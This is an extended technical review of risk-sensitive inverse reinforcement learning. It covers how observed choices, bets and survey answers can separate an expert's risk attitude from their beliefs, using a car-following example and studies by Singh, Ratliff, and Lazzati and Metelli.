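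Neth therefore uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a risk function, r, turns each probability into the weight that a person gives it in decisions. Bob's price shows that r(0.5) is 0.1. To find the rest of the function, Neth needs events whose subjective probabilities for Bob are known, and finds them by asking where Bob would rather have the prize. If Bob doesn't care which of 100 lottery tickets carries it, he must think they are all equally likely to win. This holds whatever his risk attitude, because every option is a gamble with the same two prizes. Bob's subjective probability of winning a bet on any five tickets is then 5%, and the price he will pay for that bet reveals r(0.05). Repeating this for other numbers of tickets traces out r, and we can then use r to infer Bob's belief from the price he will pay for any other bet.

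We can also skip prices and ask how many lottery tickets would make Bob indifferent between betting on the lottery and betting on the event. In the gap model, b can be the probability that the lead car brakes so hard that a car with no gap would hit it. If we offer a prize for this event, the cautious driver should be indifferent between that bet and 5 tickets out of 100, while the pessimist should need 50. Their answers therefore distinguish the two drivers, even though we couldn't tell them apart by observing unlimited trips.

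A bet on the driver's own crash would work less well, because a prize may be worth less to someone in hospital. Neth makes the usual assumption that a prize is worth the same whichever event occurs. Ramsey likewise had to start from an event that the person does not care about in itself, which he called ethically neutral. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a later version of the theory without that requirement.

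Neth's full method also takes infinitely many steps to determine r exactly, and it works only if we already know the person's utilities. The ticket comparison avoids both problems, but it measures only belief. To calculate the driver's caution, the observer must put that belief into the gap formula, along with c, k and L.

### Asking people for their probabilities

A simpler approach is to ask the expert. Economists long refused to do so, on the principle that one should believe what people do, not what they say. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) looked for the scientific basis of this principle and found very little. He argues that choices alone are not enough to study decisions under uncertainty, because many combinations of preferences and beliefs lead to the same choice.

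His clearest example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that they value fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, each with either selfish or fair preferences and one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish. One of the two believes that the chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero for an offer of nothing to certainty for an offer of everything, which makes half the most profitable offer. In the gap model, the pessimist corresponds to the selfish proposer, and an observer who attributes the long gap to caution makes the same mistake as the experimenters.

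There is evidence that people's stated probabilities are informative. In 1966 the economist Thomas Juster found that consumers' stated probabilities of buying a product predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no statements of intention. Manski reports that people answer questions about probabilities as readily as traditional survey questions, and that numbers are easier to compare than phrases such as "fairly likely", which different people understand differently. But people usually round their answers to the nearest 5%, or to the nearest 1% near 0% and 100%.

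If we asked our drivers for the chance of an accident on a single trip, both would probably round their answers to zero, since the cautious driver expects an accident on 0.01% of trips and the pessimist on 0.1%. It would be better to ask about a year of driving, which is about 890 trips. If they can do the compounding, the cautious driver should put the chance of at least one accident at 8.5% and the pessimist at 59%, which are easy to tell apart even after rounding.

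Answers about rare harms can be very far from the truth. *Individual Updating of Subjective Probability of Homicide Victimization* (Carvalho, André and Costa, 2023) uses a survey in which 4,030 residents of Fortaleza, Brazil, gave their chance of being murdered in the next twelve months. The average answer was 943 times the official rate. Some of this gap is probably due to the scale. Since the average answer cannot have exceeded 100%, the official rate was at most about 0.1%, and anyone who said even 1% was at least nine times too high. The official rate is also an average, and some respondents may have been in more danger than others, but neither this nor the scale comes close to explaining a factor of 943.

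The interviewers then told the respondents the official rate, and 95% did not change their answers. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that people may reasonably have doubted the information, and they find that better-educated interviewers were more persuasive. This is a problem for another way of separating the two drivers, which is to tell them the true value of b and see whether they change their distance. A pessimist who believed it would close the gap from 62.1 to 39.1 metres, while the cautious driver would keep the same distance. But a pessimist who did not believe it would also keep the same distance, and so could not be told apart from the cautious driver.

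### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Most researchers who infer preferences from behaviour have neither bets nor survey answers, so they assume that the people they study have correct beliefs, which economists call rational expectations. The assumption is appealing because there are so many unknowns. In a decision process with 100 states and 3 actions, an expert's policy contains 200 independent numbers. Rawat and Rust count 30,201 numbers in the rewards, beliefs and discounting that might explain this policy, and 30,000 of these are beliefs about what will happen next. A researcher who assumes correct beliefs can estimate those 30,000 from data about the world.

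Some newer IRL methods learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating the probabilities behind them. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume that the expert's beliefs are accurate. Rationality in the ordinary sense doesn't guarantee this. Manski notes that the axioms economists use to justify expected utility require beliefs to be coherent but not necessarily accurate. The pessimist in the gap model, for example, makes the right choice for someone who thinks that b is 0.5.

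In the gap model, an analyst who assumes the expert's beliefs are correct will infer a caution of w·b/b0. For the pessimist this is 10, so a machine with accurate beliefs and this inferred caution will keep a gap of 62.1 metres. That gap costs $23 more in delay per trip than a gap of 39.1 metres and saves only $9 in expected crash costs.

The analyst infers a caution of only 1 for the cautious optimist. The machine will follow at 39.1 metres and crash on 1 trip in 1,000, although the driver would have kept 62.1 metres with accurate beliefs. This is the more dangerous error, and it may also be the more common one on the road, because many drivers think they are safer than average.

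### Whether experience makes beliefs accurate

The best defence of the assumption is that experts have had years to learn the odds. Professional tennis is a good test of this because servers see the result of every point within seconds. In theory, a server should vary the direction of serves so that no other strategy gives a better chance of winning. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) found that most elite servers could win significantly more often with a different strategy. Rawat and Rust report that the study attributes this to distorted beliefs. This inference is possible because the server's reward is known in advance (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it), so the server's choices reveal their beliefs.

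*Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) is much more favourable to the players. It used nearly half a million serves from about 3,000 matches, and found that men's win rates matched the theory very closely and women's somewhat less closely. Higher-ranked players of both sexes came closer to it, as we would expect if expertise improves beliefs. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the tests, since Anderson and colleagues looked at the chance of winning a whole service game. Experience helps, but it may not remove every error even among the top players.

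A tennis player hits roughly 80 serves in a match and sees whether each one wins the point. Drivers have far less to learn from. Someone with an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 trips will have about four accidents in 45 years, and even then an estimate of that rate will have a standard error of about half its size. Heart surgeons are closer to tennis players. A surgeon who does 200 bypass operations a year with 4% mortality will see about eight deaths a year, and can get a fair idea of their rate within a few years.

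Until they have an accident, drivers who rely on their own records face the same difficulty as the observer, and their beliefs depend mostly on their starting beliefs. After 500 trips without an accident, the mean accident rates from the uniform prior and the prior close to the US average differed by a factor of about thirty. If two drivers hold these beliefs, are equally cautious and have kept the same gap until then, the model implies that they should now choose gaps that differ by about 34 metres. An analyst who assumed that both drivers had correct beliefs would attribute this whole difference to caution.

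Experts can also learn from training, statistics and other people's accidents, which may bring their beliefs closer together. But Manski points out that people who learn from others still cannot see what would have happened if those others had chosen differently. His example is young people deciding how long to stay in education, a question on which even labour economists disagree. Similarly, a driver who has always kept 62 metres has no direct experience of how dangerous 39 metres would be.

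Experimenters can make the same mistake when they set the odds themselves. Biologists and psychologists often offer an animal or a person a choice between a sure reward and a gamble with the same average, and call those who prefer the sure reward risk-averse. Field and Bonsall (2018), in *Risk evaluation and behaviour*, object that subjects who have to learn the odds by trial and error may not believe that the averages are equal. They claim to prove that such a subject will never agree with the experimenter that they are equal after a finite number of trials. That claim is too strong, because the subject's estimates can coincide by luck. In their model, suppose the sure reward is 2, the gamble pays 3 or 1 with equal probability, and the subject starts with a uniform prior. After ten trials of each option, with four wins on the gamble, the subject will value the two equally. With any other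 number of wins, the subject will prefer one of them, even without any aversion to risk.

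## Experiments that infer risk attitude from demonstrated choices

Between 2017 and 2019, robotics and control researchers developed several methods of risk-sensitive IRL, which infers risk attitudes as well as goals. Majumdar, Singh, Mandlekar and Pavone published one in 2017 and tried it on a simple driving game. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended it to longer plans and tested it on ten people in a realistic simulator. The participants had to follow an erratic lead car, much as in the car-following example above. The method predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral model did, but it is much less clear that it measured their caution.

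### Risk measures

A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into one number, and the method assumes that a driver takes the action with the lowest number. For a risk-neutral driver, the number is the expected cost. Another common risk measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR). At a level of 10%, it is the average cost of the worst 10% of cases.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that keeping a short gap gives a driver a loss of 0 on 90% of trips, 10 on the 8% that include a frightening hard stop, and 100 on the 2% that end in a collision. The expected loss is 2.8. The hard stops and collisions are the worst 10% of trips, so the CVaR at 10% is their average loss, (8 × 10 + 2 × 100)/10 = 28. A long gap gives a loss of 5 from delay on every trip, so its expected loss and CVaR are both 5. A risk-neutral driver will therefore keep the short gap, and a driver who minimizes CVaR at 10% will keep the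 long one.

The level expresses the driver's risk attitude. At 100%, CVaR is the expected cost, and as the level approaches zero, only the worst outcome counts. A driver whose level is 56% would be indifferent between these two gaps, so an observer who sees a driver choose the long gap learns only that this driver's level is below 56%.

CVaR is one of a large family, the coherent risk measures, which Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath defined in 1999 by four axioms:

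- Monotonicity: if one action never costs more than another, whatever happens, it is no riskier.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks, so diversifying never hurts.

Monotonicity is hard to dispute. Positive homogeneity is doubtful as a description of people, because it implies that anyone who would flip a coin to win $10 or lose $1 would also flip one to win $1 million or lose $100,000. But expected utility has the opposite problem. As Singh and colleagues point out, a utility function that explains even slight aversion to moderate losses implies an absurdly strong aversion to large ones.

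### The risk envelope

Artzner and colleagues also proved that every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expected cost. If Z(i) is the cost of outcome i, then

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of Σ q(i)Z(i)

where q is a list of probabilities for the outcomes and P is a set of such lists, the risk envelope. The driver acts as if an opponent will pick, from the envelope, the probabilities that make the chosen action look worst. A risk-neutral driver's envelope contains only the true probabilities, and the envelope of someone who prepares for the worst contains every possible list. CVaR at 10% lets each probability rise to at most ten times its true value. In the example, the 8% and 2% become 80% and 20%, and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 is again 28.

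An analyst therefore has to infer a set of probabilities to infer a driver's risk attitude. This appealed to Singh and colleagues because the same set can represent ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. People prefer to bet on the known urn whether the winning colour is red or black. No single belief about the unknown urn explains both choices, but an envelope that allows any mix does, because the worst case for either bet is then an urn with no winning balls.

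The drawback is that an envelope looks just like a set of beliefs, so the method inherits the problem of telling caution from pessimism.

### Cutting the envelope down

The simplest version of the method covers single decisions and assumes that the analyst knows what each action costs under each outcome. It works as follows:

1. Start with every possible list of probabilities for the lead car's manoeuvres.
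2. Take one observed action, such as a gap. Since the driver chose it, a slightly longer or shorter gap cannot have been better. Some list in the envelope must therefore make the expected cost level off at exactly this gap.
3. Among all the lists that do so, find the one that gives the observed gap its highest expected cost. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The result is a ceiling on the worst-case cost that the driver had in mind.
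4. Delete every list that would put the cost of the observed gap above this ceiling.
5. Repeat with the next action, keeping only the lists that survive.

For example, suppose the ideal gap is 6 car lengths if the leader brakes and 2 if it doesn't, and the cost is the square of the distance from the ideal. We see a driver keep a gap of 3.6. This gap is best only if the probability of braking is 40%, which gives an expected cost of 3.84. Any higher probability would give this gap a higher expected cost, so we rule out all probabilities above 40%.

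Every braking probability below 40% remains possible, so we can't tell from this gap what kind of driver we are watching. A pessimist who is certain that the leader brakes 40% of the time will keep 3.6 car lengths. So will a cautious driver who knows that the true figure is 30% but guards against anything from 20% to 40%. We could distinguish them by watching what they do when the leader's braking would help them, such as when they have fallen much too far behind. The cautious driver would then plan for a braking probability of 20%, while the pessimist would still plan for 40%. In the earlier gap model, the leader's braking was always harmful to the driver behind, so we couldn't tell the two apart however many trips we watched.

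Singh and colleagues proved that if the cost functions are strictly convex (bowl-shaped), the method's predictions of the driver's actions become exact with unlimited demonstrations from every kind of situation. The proof covers only the predictions, so the envelope may still be too large. In a simulation with three possible disturbances, the prediction error fell sharply within about ten demonstrations.

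If the analyst doesn't know the costs either, the method can constrain only the products of probabilities and cost weights. The gap model had the same difficulty, since the gap depended only on the product of caution and belief. Singh and colleagues recover approximate separate values by requiring the probabilities to sum to one and, by convention, the weights to do the same. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the recovered weights were close to the true ones, but Singh and colleagues don't guarantee that this will always work.

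### Longer tasks

When a driver plans several decisions ahead, an analyst sees only part of the plan. If the lead car accelerates, the analyst doesn't see how the driver would have reacted if it had braked. Majumdar and colleagues estimated these unseen reactions, but that becomes impractical when the driver plans several manoeuvres in a row, because each reaction depends on further unseen plans.

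Singh and colleagues therefore switched to maximum likelihood, which looks for the envelope and cost weights that make the observed driving most probable. They reduced each participant's possible moves to a short list of typical trajectories. For each one, they worked backwards from the end of the planning period to find its risk, ρ, and assumed that the driver picks trajectory u with a probability proportional to

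exp(−βρ(u))

so that less risky trajectories are more likely, and more strongly so when β is large. The envelope had eight movable faces, an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each of four manoeuvres. The computer adjusted these limits together with six cost weights, for things such as being too close, being too far behind and accelerating jerkily.

Unlike the cutting method, this version can handle an occasional bad choice, but it lacks that method's proof of convergence and its guarantee that the true envelope lies inside the estimated one.

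### Ten people behind an erratic driver

Each participant sat at a steering wheel and pedals and tried to stay as close as possible behind the leader without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leader did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. Participants were told the four manoeuvres and their timing but not the probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute to train the model and another to test it.

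The baseline was a standard IRL model that used the same cost features and assumed that drivers minimise expected cost under the true probabilities. Singh and colleagues describe three participants in detail.

| Participant | Their description | Inferred probability of braking (true value 0.3) | Reduction in distance error | Reduction in speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | highly risk-averse | 0.5 to 0.85 | 22.0% | 23.1% |
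| 5 | averse to risk and ambiguity | very low | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 4 | risk-neutral | close to the true value | 2.6% | −0.3% |

Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average, and participant 4 about three. Across all ten participants, the risk-sensitive model reduced the error in predicted distance by 2.6% to 22%, with an average of about 11%. It helped most when a crash was possible. At one point participant 2 was less than four car lengths from the leader and braked. The risk-sensitive model had assigned braking a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model's predictions varied widely and included some in which the driver moved even closer.

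These are good results for one minute of data per person, and they come from driving that was not used to fit the model. But they show only that the model predicts well, since nobody had an independent measure of the participants' risk attitudes to compare with the envelopes.

### Caution or mistaken belief

Participant 2's envelope could reflect caution, a mistaken belief about how often the leader braked, or both. A machine that knows the true probability of braking is 0.3 should copy this participant's long gap only to the extent that caution explains it.

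Taken at face value, the envelope suggests at least some mistaken belief, because it excludes the true probability of 0.3. Someone who considers only probabilities from 0.5 to 0.85 would pay up to 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the leader brakes, but the bet is worth 30 cents. A driver who knew this and simply disliked risk would never pay more than 30 cents, so their envelope would have to include 0.3.

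This depends on the lower limit of 0.5, which is probably less reliable than the upper one. The lower limit mainly affects what a driver does when it would help for the car ahead to brake. This participant was often far enough behind for that, but the model made its clearest mistakes at distances of five to six car lengths. For example, it predicted weaker acceleration than the participant chose, as if it had overestimated the chance of braking. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors partly to overfitting and suggest that more training data would help.

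Chance differences in what the participants saw also cannot explain why their envelopes differed, because the leader performed the same sequence of manoeuvres for everyone. A minute contains about 40 manoeuvres, and about 12 of them would be braking. From these, an attentive driver could estimate the probability of braking with a standard error of about 0.07, so a belief of 0.5 or more would be much too high by the end of the minute. But the training data came from that same minute, when participants were first learning how the leader behaved, so the model fits one fixed envelope to a period when their beliefs were probably changing.

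The comparison with the risk-neutral model doesn't settle the question either. That model's penalty for getting too close could be set as high as needed, and it still predicted participant 2 much less well than the risk-sensitive model, so a heavier penalty alone does not explain this driver's choices. But the risk-neutral model had to use the true probabilities, so it could predict less well whenever a driver held other beliefs, even if that driver was perfectly risk-neutral. A fairer comparison would have used a risk-neutral model with a single list of probabilities fitted to each participant. If that model had predicted as well as the risk-sensitive one, no risk attitude would have been needed to explain the choices.

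Participant 5 is also hard to interpret. The inferred envelope gave the leader's braking a very low probability and acceleration a wide range, yet this participant repeatedly braked in advance to keep a safe distance. Someone who thinks the leader will hardly ever brake has little reason to do that. The fitted numbers may reproduce the behaviour without describing what the driver thought. Asking the participants afterwards how often the leader had braked would have been an easy check.

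### Prospect theory and ride prices

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a model that could describe people who avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. They borrowed a formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk. It gives a result y, measured from some reference point, the value

v(y) = k₊y^ζ₊ for gains, and v(y) = −k₋(−y)^ζ₋ for losses.

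If k₋ is larger than k₊, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Exponents below 1 make a person cautious when choosing between gains and risk-seeking when choosing between losses.

Their method starts with a guess at these four numbers and calculates how a person with those values would behave. It then calculates how probable the demonstrated actions are under that behaviour and adjusts the numbers to make those actions more probable, repeating the process until the improvement is negligible. The original formula is infinitely steep at the reference point when the exponents are below 1, which disrupted the calculation, so Ratliff and Mazumdar also used a slightly smoothed version.

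All the tests used simulated agents. In one, agents crossed a grid with rewards and penalties, and 1,000 recorded paths were enough to recover each agent's most likely path. In another, simulated passengers in Washington, D.C. decided whether to take a ride at the current price or wait, with prices and travel times taken from real data. The method recovered the passengers' behaviour accurately, which shows that it works when people follow the assumed model and the analyst knows the odds they face.

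They also fitted the wrong model, a simpler exponential formula with a single number for risk attitude, to 10,000 samples generated from an agent with prospect-theory values. The fitted model's action probabilities were further from the agent's than the correct model's were (an average distance of 0.054 against 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1). It still reproduced the agent's most likely path, so an observer who saw only that path could not have told which theory of risk was right.

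Singh and colleagues objected that Ratliff and Mazumdar must choose the form of the value function in advance and solve the whole decision problem again each time they adjust the numbers. Ratliff and Mazumdar replied that the envelope approach does not distinguish the reward from the way a person makes decisions, and that their own four numbers are easier to interpret. Both sides have a point, but only the envelope method had been tried on people.

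### Choosing what the driver sees

Many demonstrations add no information to the cutting method, because they rule out only lists of probabilities that it has already deleted. In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, one participant's envelope still covered almost every possible list at the end. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed letting the learning system control the lead car to create more informative situations.

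The direction of each cut depends on the cost of the driver's action under each manoeuvre, so the system can estimate that direction in advance. Before each manoeuvre, the system generates a range of possible responses, predicts the direction of the cut each would produce, and compares these directions with those of earlier cuts that worked. It then gives priority to manoeuvres likely to produce cuts in new directions. Chen and colleagues tested this on six randomly generated simulated experts, with 30 runs for each. The predictions improved faster than with random manoeuvres and varied less from run to run.

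Their test with people was weaker because the lead car's manoeuvres in the simulator were random, and the researchers only checked afterwards whether their method would have preferred the informative ones. One participant kept up speed for about four seconds while closing rapidly on the leader, which showed that they thought the leader was unlikely to brake. This produced the most important cut in the session. At that point the method would have favoured acceleration, giving it a probability of 0.42 and braking only 0.20. Chen and colleagues did not run a live comparison because people tend to change their driving style between sessions to do better.

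They also acknowledge that the method assumes a fixed envelope, although people adjust theirs to what they see. This is a bigger problem for active learning than for passive observation. A leader that brakes less often because braking is uninformative gives the driver good reason to expect less braking, so the system changes the beliefs it is trying to measure.

### Later work

Some researchers have since replaced observation with questions. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) presents a method for choosing questions that reveal a person's risk aversion. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) asks people to choose between two investments and tells them the probability of each loss. As long as people accept those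 probabilities, their caution is much less likely to be confused with their beliefs about the risk. The 2026 method bases each question on earlier answers and allows for careless ones. It has to choose from a finite list of risk attitudes, such as conservative, moderate and aggressive, because different attitudes can rank the available options identically. Its error shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of questions, whereas the 2023 method's error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, partly because the 2023 method tries to learn more about the person. Reducing these errors faster doesn't help if people treat investment losses differently from crashes.

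Other studies use demonstrations to infer something other than an envelope. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) infers a utility function. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the risk attitude in advance, usually as CVaR at 5%, and infer how variable the rewards are. In one test, a simulated risk-averse agent chose a reliable goal over an uncertain one in 9 of 10 runs, and the method correctly inferred that the uncertain goal's reward was variable. The method works well as long as the assumed attitude is not too far from the real one. They leave learning that attitude from demonstrations to future work.

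Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use one risk measure for chance events with known odds and another for uncertainty about the odds themselves, whereas a single envelope combines the two. A driver might be cautious because a bad outcome is possible even at known odds, or because the odds themselves are in doubt. Their method trains a machine with a chosen attitude to each kind of risk, but does not infer either attitude from a person's behaviour.

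## How much of an expert's risk attitude behaviour can reveal

The risk-sensitive IRL methods of 2017 to 2019 assumed that a person's choice depends only on the present situation. Under that assumption, someone who already has €1,000 should gamble exactly as they would with nothing. Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli drop this assumption in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (ICML 2025) and prove several results about how much an expert's choices can reveal.

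### Utility of the total

In their model, an expert collects a reward at each of H steps and chooses the policy that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where E is the expected value and U gives the expert's utility for a total reward. U always rises, so more reward is always better. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and by convention U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. The shape of U is the expert's risk attitude. A straight line means risk neutrality, a curve that flattens as the total grows means risk aversion, and one that steepens means risk seeking.

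Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they already have €1,000. A single utility function can explain both choices. Suppose the gamble pays €150 half the time and utility is the square root of the total earned. For someone starting with nothing, the €50 has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of 6.12. For someone starting with €1,000, the figures are 32.40 for the €50 and 32.77 for the gamble.

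An observer who ignored the running total would think this person was inconsistent. Earlier gains never matter if U is a straight line or an exponential curve, but for any other shape the best choice can depend on them. In one example that Lazzati and Metelli construct, a policy that ignores the running total reaches an expected utility of at most about 2.0, and one that uses it reaches 2.44. (They give the difference as 0.5, but the equation behind that figure has no solution, and 0.45 is the most their example allows.)

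The usual methods for Markov decision processes can compute the best policy once the running total of rewards is part of the state. A driver who has lost four minutes is then in a different state from one at the same place who has lost none. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but rounding rewards to a grid limits this growth.

In standard IRL, risk aversion looks like a very large penalty for crashing, and the running total could help distinguish the two. A risk-neutral driver with a large crash penalty has no reason to change the gap because of earlier delays, but a risk-averse driver often does. A large penalty alone therefore doesn't explain a gap that depends on how the trip has gone, unless being late also changes what a minute is worth.

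Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step decision problem with money as the reward. The participants knew all the rules and probabilities, so mistaken beliefs were less of a concern than in the driving simulator. Each participant gave an answer for every combination of situation, step and money collected so far. Ten of the 15 made choices that depended on how much money they had collected.

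This is some evidence that methods should account for past rewards. But with so few people, the true share could plausibly be from 38% to 88%, and inconsistent answers would also look like dependence on the past. The result also does not show that people maximise expected utility, since prospect theory could explain the same answers.

### Many utilities fit the same choices

If nothing is random, an expert's choices reveal nothing about risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when every action has a certain result,

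argmax E[U(total)] = argmax E[total]

for every increasing U, where argmax means the set of policies that give the highest value. Cautious and bold people alike pick the largest total. A driver who knew exactly when the lead car would brake could keep the shortest gap that avoided a crash, whatever their caution.

Chance makes choices informative, but usually not informative enough to pin down U. The feasible set contains every utility function that makes the expert's policy, π_E, the best available:

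{U : J(π_E, U) = max over π of J(π, U)}

where J(π, U) is the expected utility of policy π.

The choice between €50 and the gamble shows how large this set can be. Suppose someone starts with no money, and set the scale so that U(0) = 0 and U(150) = 150. The only unknown is U(50), which is 50 for a risk-neutral person. If the gamble pays €150 half the time and nothing otherwise, its expected utility is 75, so a person who prefers the sure €50 must have a U(50) of at least 75. That person is risk-averse, but their U(50) could be anywhere from 75 up to 150.

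Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities in the same feasible set can give different results for almost any use we might make of them. For example, U(50) could be 75 for one person and 140 for another. If the chance of winning rises to 70%, the gamble is worth 105, so the first person would take it and the second would not. Changing the prizes instead of the odds can also make their choices differ. A machine that inferred 75 would be indifferent between the original gamble and the €50, so it might gamble on the person's behalf. If the true value is 140, gambling would lose 65 of the 150 points on the scale. Copying the choice it saw would avoid this mistake but would not help the machine with a new choice. The two utilities also give different values for the person's own choice, 75 and 140.

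### Learning from several environments

Watching the same person face different odds narrows the range.

| Chance that the gamble pays €150 | Person's choice | Values of U(50) that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €50 | 75 to 150 |
| 70% | gamble | 75 to 105 |
| 60% | €50 | 90 to 105 |

If we found the chance q that made the person indifferent, we would know that U(50) is exactly 150q. Economists call this a standard gamble. Lazzati and Metelli use it to prove that demonstrations can identify the whole utility function, provided we see every deterministic optimal policy in every possible environment. The environments need at least three states, two actions and two steps.

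The proof has to get around one difficulty. The good and bad outcomes of a gamble both follow the same first action, so they share its reward. A gamble that can reach the highest total, H, must start with a reward of 1, so its bad outcome cannot be 0. The proof therefore links three gambles, each with its own indifference point:

U(1.5) = q₁H + (1 − q₁)U(1)

U(1) = q₂U(1.5) + (1 − q₂)U(0.5)

U(0.5) = q₃U(1)

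These three equations determine the three unknown utilities. For example, if H is 2 and the expert is indifferent at one half each time, the solutions are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the expert is risk neutral. Further gambles fill in the rest of the curve.

We can't observe an expert in every possible environment, but we need far fewer for an approximate answer. Each well-chosen gamble halves the range of possible values for U(50), so ten would narrow it from between 0 and 150 to within about 0.15. The expert must also know the odds, which is a harder requirement to meet. If someone thinks the gamble pays half as often as it really does, they will become indifferent only when the true chance is twice as high as it should be, and we will infer a U(50) twice as high as the real one. Repeating the gamble at other odds doesn't correct this if the person always halves them.

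The proof also assumes that we know the rewards, such as how bad a crash is compared with a minute's delay. Lazzati and Metelli leave the problem of learning rewards and utilities together to future work.

If no more environments are available, a machine can still choose sensibly while several explanations remain possible. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the action whose worst possible loss across the feasible set is smallest. They developed this rule for unknown rewards, but it also works for unknown utilities. Suppose we know only that U(50) is between 75 and 105, and a machine must choose for the person between €50 and a 65% chance of €150, which is worth 97.5. Taking the €50 could lose up to 22.5 points, while gambling could lose at most 7.5, so the machine should gamble.

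A machine that assumed the most cautious utility in the range would have taken the €50, so the worst-case rule differs from always being cautious. The rule also gives engineers an upper limit on the loss from ambiguity, 7.5 points here, which helps them decide whether to collect more demonstrations.

### Two algorithms

Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms for finding utilities that fit. CATY-UL tests a utility function that the analyst proposes:

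1. Try every action in every state many times to estimate the transition probabilities.
2. Add up the rewards in each demonstration, and average the proposed utility over these totals. This estimates the expert's expected utility.
3. Compute the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve.
4. Subtract the expert's figure from the highest one, and add up the differences across environments. Accept the proposed utility if the sum is below a chosen tolerance.

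To find a utility that fits the expert's behaviour, TRACTOR-UL starts from a guess, computes the best policy for it, and compares the totals this policy would produce with the expert's. It lowers the utility of totals that the policy reaches more often than the expert did, and raises the utility of totals that the policy reaches less often. It then adjusts the utility curve so that the curve never falls and is nowhere too steep, and repeats the process. The final answer is the average of all the guesses.

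On the lab members' answers, TRACTOR-UL converged much faster with large steps than with small ones. Lazzati and Metelli think this is partly because so many utilities fit a single environment that even large steps can reach one. In simulations with several environments, smaller steps could work better, as we would expect if fewer utilities fit all of them.

### How luck gets back in

CATY-UL estimates the expert's expected utility from the totals the expert actually received, so the estimate depends on luck. If a driver's accident rate is 1 in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that 100 demonstrations contain no accident and the estimate therefore doesn't include one.

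To see which way this biases the result, suppose a crash has utility 0, arriving on time has utility 100, and arriving late has an unknown utility v. A more cautious driver has a higher v, because being late seems trivial to them compared with crashing. The short gap gets the driver there on time but leads to a crash on 1 trip in 1,000, so its expected utility is 99.9. The long gap makes the driver late and leads to a crash on 1 trip in 10,000, so its expected utility is 0.9999v. A driver who keeps the short gap must have a v of at most about 99.91.

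After 100 clean trips, CATY-UL gives this driver a score of 100. No policy can have an expected utility that high, because both gaps carry some risk of a crash. Whatever v is, the driver seems to have done better than the best possible policy, so CATY-UL accepts every value of v. Luck has widened the feasible set only towards caution, because the values CATY-UL wrongly accepts are all above 99.91 and describe someone more cautious than the driver.

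If one of the 100 trips ends in a crash, the score falls to 99. The best policy then beats the driver by at least 0.9 points for every v. With a strict tolerance, CATY-UL therefore rejects every v, and the driver seems to have chosen badly by any standard. The score is right on average, but about nine records in ten overstate how good the driver is.

This is consistent with the paper's guarantees, which allow for an error that shrinks as the data grow. But 100 trips are far too few to rule out the wrong values of v. Under each of them, the short gap is at most 0.09 points worse than the best policy, while the score has a standard error of about 0.32. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take about 11,000 trips, or 12 years of average US driving.

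TRACTOR-UL does better in this example. It holds the utilities of the best and worst totals fixed, and the missing crash changes only how often those two totals occur, so it doesn't affect the search for v. But this requires transition probabilities that include the crash. If the samples used to estimate those probabilities contain no crashes either, TRACTOR-UL will never move from its first guess.

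An analyst who can see the gap can instead combine it with a separate estimate of the crash rate at that gap. This gives 99.9 directly, however lucky the driver was.

### Matching the expert's outcomes

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, avoid the ambiguity about the expert's utility by not inferring a utility at all. They train a machine to reproduce the expert's whole distribution of total rewards, whereas earlier methods matched only the average and the CVaR at one level. They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the totals in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other.

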